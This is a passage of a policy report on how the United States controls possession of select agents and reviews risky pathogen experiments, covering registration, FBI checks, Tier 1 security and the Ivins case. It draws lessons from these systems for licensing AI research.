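# US Oversight of Dangerous Pathogen Research and Its Use as a Model for Licensing AI Research

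## Two systems: control of possession and review of experiments

In the United States, two federal systems govern research on dangerous pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run jointly, controls who may hold certain disease-causing organisms and poisons. Anyone who knowingly keeps one without registering commits a crime. The second system, experiment review, considers what a proposed study might create and works mainly through the terms federal agencies attach to research funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, rebuilt this second system.

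Both systems developed piecemeal. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, describes American laboratory oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, much of it a response to particular events. A mail-order purchase of plague bacteria and the anthrax letters of 2001 led to the possession rules, and a dispute over bird flu experiments ten years later led to much of experiment review.

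### The basic terms

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium, fungus or other infectious agent that can cause disease in people, animals or plants. A toxin is a poison produced by a living thing, such as ricin, which comes from castor beans. Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on the federal control list.

Biosafety protects people from pathogens, while biosecurity keeps pathogens away from people who would use them to do harm. *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024), a statement to a Senate committee by a former science policy director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives this usual short distinction. A sealed cabinet is a biosafety measure, while a freezer lock and a background check are biosecurity measures.

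Laboratories match their precautions to the work on a scale of four biosafety levels, which CDC and NIH set out in a joint manual:

- Level 1 suits well-understood microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Staff usually work on open benches.
- Level 2 suits agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. The laboratory restricts access during work, and staff use cabinets or other containment for anything that might splash or form an aerosol.
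- Level 3 suits agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when a person inhales them. The building itself needs special engineering.
- Level 4 suits dangerous and exotic agents that spread through the air in a laboratory and often kill, or for which no vaccine or treatment exists.

The institution picks the biosafety level for each project, in consultation with the lead scientist, after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. The manual is advisory, but some agencies require grant recipients to follow it. The level does not determine whether a laboratory must register with the government. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out, a level 3 or level 4 laboratory that handles no select agents does not have to register with the FSAP, so the programme's figures may understate how many such laboratories exist.

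An institutional biosafety committee is a local panel that reviews research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material under guidelines that NIH first issued in 1976. Many institutions also voluntarily send their committees other hazardous biological work.

Gain of function means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes often occur in nature, and researchers induce them for many ordinary purposes. The policy dispute concerns the much smaller body of work that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term became common in public debate in 2011, when people used it for two projects on H5N1 bird flu. Virologists objected early on that the term was too broad for this narrow subject, and the objection persists.

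Dual use research is legitimate work whose results could be used for harm as well as good. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is the policy term for cases where someone could use the results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm.

### How possession came under the law

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had belonged to the white supremacist Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a large repository of microorganisms in Maryland. A telephone operator there became suspicious and alerted the authorities, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Police seized the freeze-dried bacteria before anyone could revive them. Harris was first charged with receiving stolen property, which carried at most 18 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. He later pleaded guilty to one count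 of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

Both charges concerned how Harris had obtained the bacteria. The federal biological weapons statute of the time punished people who held an agent for use as a weapon, but Harris claimed to be researching a book. The CDC later explained in a brochure on its programme that no licensing, registration or safety requirements applied to people who transferred pathogens within the country, and nobody had to report a transfer to the federal government.

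Congress responded to the Harris case with Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, to regulate transfers of select agents. The rules took effect on 15 April 1997. They were perhaps too closely fitted to the Harris case, because they imposed new duties on laboratories that sent or received a select agent but none on laboratories that simply kept cultures they already had.

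In October 2001, someone sent four letters containing anthrax through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, and decontaminating the affected offices cost more than $23 million, according to *Bioterrorism*, the Federal Select Agent Program's short history of the programme. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law that month, made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent. The term covers fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, people who have been committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also covers nationals of countries that the State Department has found to sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

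The PATRIOT Act also made it a crime to hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. But a scientist with a clean record and a research purpose could keep anthrax without telling the government.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) required HHS and USDA to regulate the possession and use of select agents as well as their transfer. It also made unregistered possession a crime for anyone, with up to five years in prison. The same maximum applies to anyone who transfers a select agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. The resulting possession rules (42 CFR Part 73, 7 CFR Part 331 and 9 CFR Part 121) took effect on 7 February 2003.

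Nearby sections of Title 18 of the U.S. Code set heavier sentences. Possessing an agent for use as a weapon can carry life imprisonment, and unauthorised possession of the smallpox virus carries at least 25 years.

### Who does what

CDC oversees select agents that threaten people, and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service oversees those that threaten livestock, crops and their products. The two agencies share responsibility for pathogens that threaten both people and animals, which the law calls overlap agents. Each department has its own statute and list, and the agricultural statute, in the U.S. Code's *Enhancing Controls on Dangerous Biological Agents and Toxins*, has a separate part on coordination over the overlap agents. In practice the two agencies run one programme, which in 2022 had 234 registered entities (institutions authorised to hold named select agents) and 8,516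 registered individuals.

Anyone seeking access to a select agent must first pass a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks whether they are a restricted person. If an institution breaks the possession rules, the HHS inspector general can investigate and impose civil fines.

The agencies that fund the research, notably NIH, are responsible for reviewing experiments. The scientist and the institution assess the proposal first, and under the July 2026 policy a single government-wide body then advises the agency on the riskiest work still eligible for funding.

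| | Control of possession | Review of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Possessing, using or transferring a select agent | A study that could make a biological agent more dangerous |
| Who decides | CDC or USDA, after FBI checks on people | The funding agency, with advice from an independent review body on potential dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Legal basis | The 2002 Bioterrorism Act and the possession rules | An executive order and the July 2026 policy, through the terms of grants and contracts |
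| Are private laboratories bound? | Yes, whoever pays for the work | Only if the institution takes federal money for life sciences research |
| Worst penalty | Five years in prison for unregistered possession; ten for a restricted person | Loss of current funding and up to five years' exclusion from federal life sciences funds, plus any penalties under existing law |

The two systems overlap at one point. The possession rules list a few restricted experiments that a registered entity may not begin without specific approval, so the FSAP reviews those experiments as well as controlling possession.

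### Licences and funding conditions

A licence is permission that the law requires before an activity may begin, and the authority that grants it can refuse, suspend or revoke it. FSAP registration is a licence in this sense. Wolinetz called the programme a series of licensing requirements for facilities and individuals, and the only actual regulation in the American biosecurity framework.

A funding condition is a duty that an institution takes on by accepting federal money, so it does not apply to institutions that don't take the money. The government is acting as a customer, and its main sanction is to stop paying.

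A university that studies anthrax on a federal grant is subject to both systems. A company that studies anthrax entirely with its own money must register, because anthrax is a select agent, but no funding agency reviews its plans. If the same company studied a virus that is not on the list, neither system would apply, however ambitious the experiment. The U.S. Government acknowledged in a footnote to the July 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities would take further statutory action.

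Breaching funding conditions can still bring penalties, from the loss of a grant to debarment, a bar on further federal awards. Because the institution holds the grant, rather than the individual scientist, one laboratory's breach can put the whole institution's funding at risk. Wolinetz observed that institutions often comply with award terms as if they had the force of law. Mondaq's legal summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) warned that institutions that wrongly certify their compliance with the July 2026 policy may also face claims under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding the government.

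Funding conditions can also apply beyond the project that the government pays for. The NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material cover all such research at an institution that receives NIH support for any of it, including privately sponsored projects. Funding agencies have even required foreign laboratories to admit inspectors from the select agent programme. A domestic licence could not impose that requirement, because American law does not bind those laboratories.

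The two instruments also differ in how easily the government can change them. NIH has amended its guidelines dozens of times. A criminal prohibition needs exact wording, and an error in the wording can stay in force for years. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) describes one such error. In 2004 Congress tied the possession crime to two numbered sections of the HHS regulations. Three months later HHS moved part of its list of agents to a different section, which left ricin and other agents outside the crime. The gap was discovered after police in Georgia found a substance in William Christopher Gibbs's car that tested positive for ricin. Prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession in 2017, but a federal judge dismissed the indictment in 2018 because the statute as written did not cover ricin. Congress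 corrected the text in July 2019, about fourteen years after the error arose.

On balance, a licence is a stronger control on a laboratory that does not want oversight, because the laboratory can avoid the review of experiments by declining federal money. A licence is also more rigid, and under the FSAP it covers only listed agents and toxins.

Writers on AI policy are interested in these systems because the United States has already applied both to research that promises large benefits but could do harm far outside the laboratory. Anyone who drafts a licence for AI research has to decide whether it should cover something a developer holds, such as a trained model, or an experiment the developer plans to run. Funding also matters, because private companies pay for most of the largest AI models and a condition on federal grants would not cover those models. The problem with lists may also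 get worse in biology itself, where Wolinetz expects AI to bring forward the time when identifying risks by the name of the pathogen no longer works.

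## Deciding whether a material is covered

A laboratory has to know whether anything it holds or expects to receive is a select agent. A published list names the agents, and rules define what each entry covers. If a material is covered, the laboratory must register, meet the terms of an exemption or give the material up.

### The list and the criteria for it

The list has 63 entries, according to a fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program (2025). HHS and USDA each keep one part of the list and share a third part for overlap agents. USDA divides its own part between animal and plant diseases. The counts below come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List*.

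| Part of the list | Entries | Of which Tier 1 | Familiar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS | 36 | 9 | Smallpox, Ebola and plague; ricin and botulinum neurotoxins |
| Overlap | 8 | 4 | Anthrax, Nipah virus, Rift Valley fever virus |
| USDA, animals | 13 | 2 | Foot-and-mouth disease virus, African swine fever virus, avian influenza virus |
| USDA, plants | 6 | 0 | *Ralstonia solanacearum*, which causes bacterial wilt |

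The list does not include every pathogen that can do great harm. It omits the virus that causes COVID-19, although it includes the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak.

The legal test is whether an agent has the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety or, for USDA, to animals, plants or their products. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, HHS must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it spreads to people, and whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work. HHS must also consider any other criteria it finds appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

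CDC divides these criteria into narrower factors. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the Federal Register rule that last revised the HHS list, includes among them the death rate, stability in air, ease of production, ease of genetic alteration, and difficulty of cleanup. The statute sets no cut-off for any of these factors, so listing an agent remains a matter of judgement.

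USDA weighs similar factors for animals and crops, along with the effect on the sale of farm products. Since the 2018 Farm Bill, it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that loss would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a proposed rule from USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), sets out this test. The HHS criteria do not mention the effect on research, although HHS could consider it under "any other criteria".

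### Tier 1

Fifteen of the 63 entries are Tier 1 agents, which have the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. An entity that holds one must have stronger security, an occupational health programme and extra checks on its staff. President Obama ordered a review in 2010 to rank the list by risk, and an amendment to the possession rules created the Tier 1 category in 2012.

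HHS applied the standard in December 2024 when it moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, although nine of the ten public comments opposed the change. Most objectors saw too little reason to treat Nipah differently from other listed pathogens in the highest risk group. CDC answered that Nipah spreads between people, can infect at a low dose and kills an estimated 40 to 100 percent of those who fall ill. The change also cost laboratories little, because every entity registered for Nipah was already registered for another Tier 1 agent.

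The other decision concerned the bacteria that make botulinum neurotoxin. HHS had proposed to remove them from Tier 1 but keep the toxin there, because the bacteria themselves do not normally cause disease. When it published the final rule in the Federal Register, HHS still said that the bacteria do not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them in Tier 1 because separating them from the toxin would have made the rules harder to administer. A laboratory that grows the bacteria may also produce the toxin, so staff would have had to work out which rules applied at each step, and HHS expected difficulty in checking compliance.

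### What counts besides the organism

The possession rules cover more than whole, natural organisms. In HHS's part of the list, a genetically modified select agent is still a select agent. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, even if no virus exists yet. They cover genetic material that codes for the toxic form of a listed toxin too, if a living cell or a test-tube system could make the toxin from it.

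The rules cover toxins only above a set amount. A toxin cannot multiply, so the danger depends on the quantity. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins, 100 milligrams for staphylococcal enterotoxins (a cause of food poisoning) and 1,000 milligrams for ricin. Each limit applies to the total that one lead scientist, treating physician, veterinarian, manufacturer or distributor controls at any time.

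Anyone who transfers a listed toxin in an amount below the limit must still identify the recipient, record the recipient's legitimate need for it and report suspicious activity to CDC. HHS can ask for those records without notice.

The toxin limits rest partly on models of attacks. HHS reviewed Department of Homeland Security models of people inhaling or swallowing listed toxins and found that conotoxins, which come from cone snails, were about as lethal as toxins with much higher limits. It then doubled the conotoxin limit to 200 milligrams in December 2024.

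### What the rules leave out

The rules allow two kinds of relief, exclusions and exemptions. An exclusion removes a material from the rules altogether. An exemption leaves the material on the list but excuses a particular holder from registering, as long as the holder meets certain conditions.

Exclusions are mainly for attenuated strains, which have lost much of their power to cause disease and which laboratories often use. Such a strain stays under the rules until someone applies in writing, with scientific evidence, and HHS or USDA decides that it poses no severe threat. The agencies publish each exclusion so that other laboratories can rely on it. The rules apply again if anyone later manipulates the strain in a way that restores or increases its virulence. The Pasteur strain of anthrax remains on the overlap list, though outside Tier 1. APHIS considered removing it in 2020 but decided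 to keep it.

Dead material is also outside the rules, but the laboratory has to show that it is dead. It must use an inactivation procedure it has validated and confirm the result with a viability test, which checks whether anything in the sample can still grow or infect. The laboratory may validate the procedure on a similar, safer strain, but if strains are known to differ in resistance to the treatment, it must also validate the procedure on the more resistant ones.

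The rules also exclude select agents in their natural environment, including those in naturally infected animals. APHIS gives the example of a poultry flock with highly pathogenic avian influenza. The farmer does not need to register to own the birds, although other disease-control rules may restrict their movement. If a research facility buys birds from that flock to expose healthy birds to them, the possession rules cover both the study and the animals.

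Some exclusions depend on telling close relatives apart. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, or clades, and only clade I is regulated as a select agent, but a holder can use the exclusion for clade II only if it can identify the virus as such. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the diagnostic tests in use could not always identify the clade, and the FSAP told laboratories to treat virus of unknown clade as a select agent. HHS later proposed to list clade I alone, then dropped the proposal because it would have changed more than the name.

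### A select agent in a patient's sample

Suppose a hospital laboratory cultures blood from a patient with a fever and identifies *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis. The bacterium is a Tier 1 overlap agent. The hospital has never registered with the FSAP, so without an exemption it would be breaking the law.

The diagnostic exemption covers this case. Clinical laboratories cannot know in advance what a specimen contains, so a rule without the exemption would push a great many of them to register just in case. The hospital keeps the exemption by taking three steps:

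1. It secures the culture against theft, loss and release.
2. It reports the identification to CDC or USDA.
3. Within seven calendar days it destroys the culture on site or transfers it to a registered entity. A transfer needs the FSAP's approval beforehand. The receiving laboratory may want the culture for further tests or research.

Specimens from the patient have a separate deadline. The hospital may keep taking and testing samples during treatment, but must destroy or transfer them within seven calendar days of the end of care. According to APHIS, an admitted patient's care ends at discharge, and a follow-up visit six months later starts a new period of care. The same seven-day deadline applies to contaminated waste from the patient's treatment.

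If the hospital wants to keep the culture for teaching or research, it needs to register. The exemption only gives it time to make a diagnosis and dispose of the material safely.

One commenter on the 2024 rule argued that keeping clade I monkeypox on the list could still hamper wastewater monitoring and burden under-resourced clinics. HHS replied that the exemption already allowed rapid diagnosis. This addresses the concern about clinics better than the one about wastewater monitoring, because a sewage sample does not come from a patient under care.

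The exemption does not help an institution that finds an old vial at the back of a freezer. Since 2003 the FSAP has received at least 100 reports from institutions that discovered a select agent they were not registered to hold. Many vials belonged to researchers who had left without handing them over. Others were labeled with obsolete pathogen names, or had already sat unused for decades when the rules were introduced. Under the agencies' policy, the finder must report the discovery immediately.

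CDC and APHIS want to write that duty into the text of the rules. They proposed this in January 2024 and also proposed a dedicated form, because institutions had been reporting finds on a form meant for thefts, losses and releases. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws, describes a notice of 8 September 2026 under which comments on the new form are due by 9 November.

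### Keeping the list current

Congress requires both departments to review and republish their lists at least every two years. Committees of federal scientists assess the agents and recommend changes, which the departments then propose to the public.

The latest full round took almost five years, far longer than two. CDC and APHIS asked for comments in March 2020, and the committee advising CDC met seven times between June and December of that year. The departments published proposed rules in January 2024 and final rules on 17 December 2024, and the changes took effect on 16 January 2025. The law sets a deadline for reviewing the list, but even a review that starts on time can take this long to change it.

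The main change was the removal of three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and wildlife and can cause a long feverish illness in people. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, 325 favoured removing at least one of the three. Ranchers, state veterinarians and researchers argued that listing had slowed work on tests and wildlife vaccines and discouraged scientists from entering the field. HHS cited the low death rate, the rarity of spread between people and the availability of treatment. USDA also removed African horse sickness virus and a crop pathogen, *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*.

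The departments can add an agent much faster. On 17 November 2021 HHS listed any chimeric virus that results from deliberately altering SARS-CoV-2, the COVID-19 virus, to include genetic material for the earlier SARS virus's virulence factors, which help it cause disease. HHS published the final rule explaining the basis for the listing sixteen months later, in March 2023.

With that one addition and the five removals, the number of agents and toxins regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program fell from 67 in 2020 to 63 today. As of February 2026, HHS had not amended its part of the list again.

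### What a list misses

A list suits a criminal law because a scientist can check an organism against it in minutes and an inspector can compare it with the contents of a freezer. A prosecutor must prove what was in the vial, but not what anyone expected it to do. The failed ricin prosecution of 2018 showed that a court expects the possession crime to be worded precisely, and a list can meet that standard more easily than a general description of danger.

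The weakness of a list is that somebody has to recognise an agent as a threat before it can be added, and recognition may not be enough. In 2024, one commenter asked why H2N2 influenza, the type that caused the 1957 pandemic, was not listed when government scientists had warned that it could cause another. HHS replied only that it would keep assessing changes in later reviews. Another commenter wanted the list to cover any strain similar enough to the Ebola viruses, whether natural or artificial. HHS declined, saying the test was whether scientists classify a virus in the genus *Ebolavirus*.

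The synthesis of horsepox virus is a well-known example of work that a list did not cover. News emerged in 2017 that a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox but is not known as a serious danger to people. The US list includes six poxviruses but not horsepox, so a US laboratory could have done the same work without registering. The US rules would not have applied to Evans's experiment in any case, because it took place in Canada.

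Horsepox probably does not pose a severe enough threat for HHS to add it to the list. Critics worried mainly about what the work implied for smallpox, and controls on possessing a virus do little to limit that kind of knowledge. The case is therefore a stronger argument for reviewing experiments than for lengthening the list.

One possible fix is to define select agents by genetic sequence instead of by name. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined this idea in *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010). Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and that this would not change in the foreseeable future. It saw more promise in a narrower use of sequences, to help decide whether a new or altered organism was close enough to a listed agent to count as one. That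 would clarify what each entry covers, but it would still start from a list of known threats. The study is sixteen years old, so its forecast should be retested before anyone relies on it.

The other fix is to define the regulated activity by its outcome, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, whatever the organism. The July 2026 policy lists seven such outcomes. This kind of definition can cover a virus that nobody has listed or even made yet, but it leaves much less certainty about what is covered, because a scientist has to predict an experiment's result before running it, and two competent reviewers may predict differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will complicate the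 rules on what the government will fund.

A commenter on the 2024 rule told HHS that a list no longer suits a world of engineered and unknown agents, and asked for a programme with tiers based on risk. HHS replied in the Federal Register that the statute requires a list, that HHS already considers contagiousness, and that it might add more tiers at the next review. It also acknowledged that dangerous agents are becoming easier to synthesise, and promised to study the risk. More tiers would sort the listed agents better but would not cover unlisted ones, and only Congress could replace the list.

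Within those limits, HHS can still write an entry that describes a product of research, as it did for SARS chimeras and, earlier, for reconstructed forms of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Both entries are narrow enough for a laboratory to know whether it has made the material described. But each covers only a combination that officials had already thought of, so entries like these can't replace a review of what a new experiment might produce.

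## Registering a laboratory and clearing its staff

A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent needs a certificate of registration before the agent arrives. If the hospital that cultured *Burkholderia pseudomallei* from a patient wants to study the bacterium, it can't keep the culture while it applies, because the diagnostic exemption runs out after seven days and an application can take years. It has to destroy the culture or send it to a registered entity, and can obtain the bacterium again only after the FSAP has inspected its laboratory and cleared its staff.

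### The application

The applicant fills in APHIS/CDC Form 1 and sends it to CDC for HHS agents or to APHIS for USDA agents. An applicant that wants an overlap agent, as the hospital does, may apply to either agency but not both. The agency it chooses leads on all later dealings.

On the form, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the applicant provides:

- information about the facility
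- a list of the select agents it wants to possess, use or transfer
- a list of the people who will have access to them
- a description of the work
- details of where the work will take place.

These answers set the limits of the registration certificate. Under CDC's rules, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, a certificate covers specific agents, specific activities and one physical location. The location may be a room, a building or a group of buildings, as long as one official can supervise all of it. A university with laboratories in two distant cities would therefore normally need two registrations.

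A registered entity must comply with the rules for every agent and toxin on its certificate, even those it does not currently hold. An unregistered laboratory may keep a small amount of ricin below the limit, but one that has registered for ricin must follow the rules however little it has. An institution therefore has a good reason to take an agent off its certificate when a project ends.

After receiving the form, the FSAP inspects the site to check the information and confirm that the applicant can comply. It may also ask for the applicant's written safety and security plans. It issues the certificate only after this review.

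In 2024 the FSAP had 15 applications for new registrations, 12 of them left over from earlier years. It approved seven, and two applicants withdrew. One of the seven approved applications had been submitted in 2019, while another was submitted and approved in 2024. The annual report doesn't explain the delays. Applicants may have caused some of them, since the FSAP will not issue a certificate until the laboratory meets every requirement.

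A laboratory can also come under the rules when the government lists an agent the laboratory already holds. HHS added the SARS virus and two haemorrhagic fever viruses, Lujo and Chapare, in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). Holders had about two months, until 4 December 2012, to tell CDC what they had. Unregistered holders had until April 2013 to meet all the rules.

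### The responsible official

Every registered entity must appoint a responsible official with the authority and control to make sure the entity follows the possession rules. In a university this is often the head of biosafety. The official must be on site often enough to supervise the work and respond to incidents, and must arrange an inspection of each registered space at least once a year. An individual who registers in their own name becomes the responsible official.

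The entity may also name alternates, who act when the official is away and need the same clearance. An entity that loses its responsible official must tell the FSAP immediately. According to the eCFR, it may then continue to possess or use select agents only if it appoints someone else who has already passed a security risk assessment. A small laboratory with no cleared alternate could have to stop its work with select agents because one person resigned. Changes of responsible official are routine, and the FSAP approved 46 of them in 2024.

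In January 2024, APHIS proposed to state explicitly that nobody may be the responsible official at more than one registered entity, or be the only alternate at one while serving as the responsible official at another. As of August 2026, CDC's section on registration still contained no such limit.

### Changing the work

A certificate lasts at most three years. USDA's rule for plant pathogens has the same limit, as FindLaw's *Registration and related security risk assessments* shows. But an active laboratory will deal with the FSAP much more often than every three years, because it must get approval before it changes anything on the certificate, including adding a room, an agent or a line of research.

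The Federal Select Agent Program approved 21 renewals in 2024, while 960 amendments needed its review. Of those amendments, 794 added, removed or changed a "work objective", the description of what a lead scientist is doing with an agent. Only 58 concerned an address, a building or a room.

The FSAP spends much of its time reviewing research plans, although people usually describe it as a programme that controls materials. It reviews them mainly to decide whether the laboratory's rooms, precautions and staff suit the work. Apart from the restricted experiments described below, the rules don't require it to judge whether an experiment is worth its risk.

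### How many laboratories and people

At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered entities, and 8,902 people were approved to use select agents. The number of entities has mostly fallen since 2015, while the number of approved people has risen from 8,516 in 2022.

These counts come from the 2024 report, which was published in September 2025 and was still the newest on CDC's web page *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* in July 2026. The number of entities may well have dropped since 2024, because the three *Brucella* species that left the list in January 2025 were the agents most often registered with CDC, and a laboratory that held no other listed agents no longer needs a certificate.

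### The FBI check

Anyone who will have access to a select agent must first pass a security risk assessment. Access includes the ability to obtain an agent, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if the job never involves opening it. A cleaner or repairer without approval may enter only if an approved person escorts them the whole time.

The check works as follows:

1. The entity adds the person to its registration through the FSAP's online system, which produces an identifying number.
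2. The person sends an application form and fingerprints to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group.
3. The group searches electronic records for anything that would disqualify the applicant.
4. The FSAP uses the result to grant or refuse access.

The FBI looks mainly for restricted persons, a group that Congress defined in 2001 to include fugitives, unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes. Congress has since added members and agents of terrorist organisations. Anyone in these categories is barred automatically. Whether a conviction counts depends on the sentence the crime could have carried, so someone who received only probation thirty years ago may still be restricted.

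The FSAP may also refuse access to anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, or of knowing involvement with a group that engages in terrorism or intentional violence. In these cases the government has some discretion, and can limit a person's access instead of refusing it.

The entity and the people who own or control it also need clearance. In an ordinary company, those people are anyone who owns at least half of it and any manager responsible for the select agents or for the staff who handle them. In a charity or private university, they are only the managers. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the check on the institution and its owners, but not from the checks on their staff.

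Approval to handle select agents lasts three years, and one assessment can cover work at several institutions. In 2024 the FSAP granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, as the Federal Select Agent Program reported:

| Reason | People refused |
|---|---|
| In the country illegally | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 6 |
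| Unlawful drug use | 3 |
| A formal finding of mental incapacity | 1 |
| Under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison | 1 |

That is about four refusals for every thousand approvals, and the yearly total has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015. The low figure doesn't show how well the check works, because the disqualifying categories are public and many people who fall into them probably never apply.

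Anyone the FSAP refuses has 180 days to appeal in writing and must give a factual basis. In practice the applicant has to show that the record is wrong, for instance that the conviction belongs to someone else. Four people appealed in 2024 and all four lost. The National Research Council's 2009 study *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* recommended that appeals also consider the circumstances behind a disqualifying record. That seems sensible for an old and minor offence, but Congress would probably have to change the law, because it is a crime for a restricted person to possess a select agent.

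### The three plans

Every registered entity must write security, biosafety and incident-response plans based on its own site and agents. The government sets what each plan has to achieve and leaves many of the details to the entity.

**The security plan** is meant to prevent theft, loss, release and unauthorised access. It covers locks and barriers, the inventory, visitors, lost keys, suspicious packages, computer systems and what happens to a person's access when they leave. The rules define information security to include keeping records accurate and available as well as secret, since an altered inventory could hide a missing vial.

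**The biosafety plan** describes the hazards of each agent and the matching precautions, including protective clothing, containment equipment and decontamination. The institution must consider the CDC and NIH biosafety manual when writing the plan. If it ignores the manual, it will have trouble convincing an inspector that its precautions are adequate.

**The incident-response plan** sets out who does what after a theft, spill, security breach, fire, power cut, bomb threat or storm.

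The entity must review all three plans every year and test them with drills or exercises. It must also train staff before they start work with select agents and give them refresher training each year.

### What Tier 1 adds

The hospital's bacterium is a Tier 1 agent, so these basic plans would not be enough.

| Subject | Every registered entity | Added for Tier 1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI check every three years | The institution's own assessment before access, then continuing monitoring |
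| Barriers | Measures that fit the site and the agent | At least three barriers between the public and the agent |
| Alarms | As the site assessment requires | Intrusion detection whenever the space is empty |
| Armed or police response | A plan for security breaches | Arrival within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold an intruder until help comes |
| Working hours | Access for cleared staff only | Specific approval to enter outside normal hours |
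| Health | Precautions under the biosafety plan | Enrolment in an occupational health programme |
| Training | Safety, security and incident response | Yearly briefings on insider threats |

A barrier here means a physical structure designed to keep unauthorised people out, so a perimeter fence, a locked building and a locked laboratory would count as three barriers. The occupational health programme serves safety as well as security, because a doctor who knows that a patient works with plague is less likely to mistake its early symptoms for flu.

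President Obama's 2010 order, which led to Tier 1, was partly meant to reduce the burden on laboratories. The order, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, notes concern that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. Limiting the heaviest duties to a few agents was supposed to help, but 119 of the 230 registered entities held a Tier 1 agent in 2024, so just over half had the extra duties.

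### Bruce Ivins and the cleared insider

Fences and alarms do little to stop someone who is allowed into the laboratory. This risk became clear with the case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In August 2008 the FBI and the Justice Department said that he had sent the anthrax letters and had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself days earlier, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

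Part of that evidence was genetic. The anthrax in the letters contained several unusual variants, and investigators found the same combination in a flask of spores that Ivins looked after. Only a few of the more than one thousand samples they collected from laboratories had that combination, and they traced them back to the flask. The Justice Department also relied on his late nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings, and on what it saw as his attempts to mislead the investigation.

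The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the science. Its committee reported in February 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The committee said the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and that the FBI had not done enough to rule this out. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not assess the rest of the evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty.

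The case for monitoring staff doesn't depend on his guilt, though, because he had been treated for psychological problems whether or not he sent the letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists studied his medical records with a court's permission, and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of serious psychological problems. They believed this history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance, and that the Army could have discovered it by following up information it had access to. The panel accepted the FBI's account of the crime, which some of his colleagues disputed.

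None of this made Ivins a restricted person. The law bars anyone an authority has formally committed to a mental institution or judged mentally incapable. It doesn't bar people for seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily or sending a colleague a worrying email. Ivins kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI checks began in 2003.

### What suitability checks can detect

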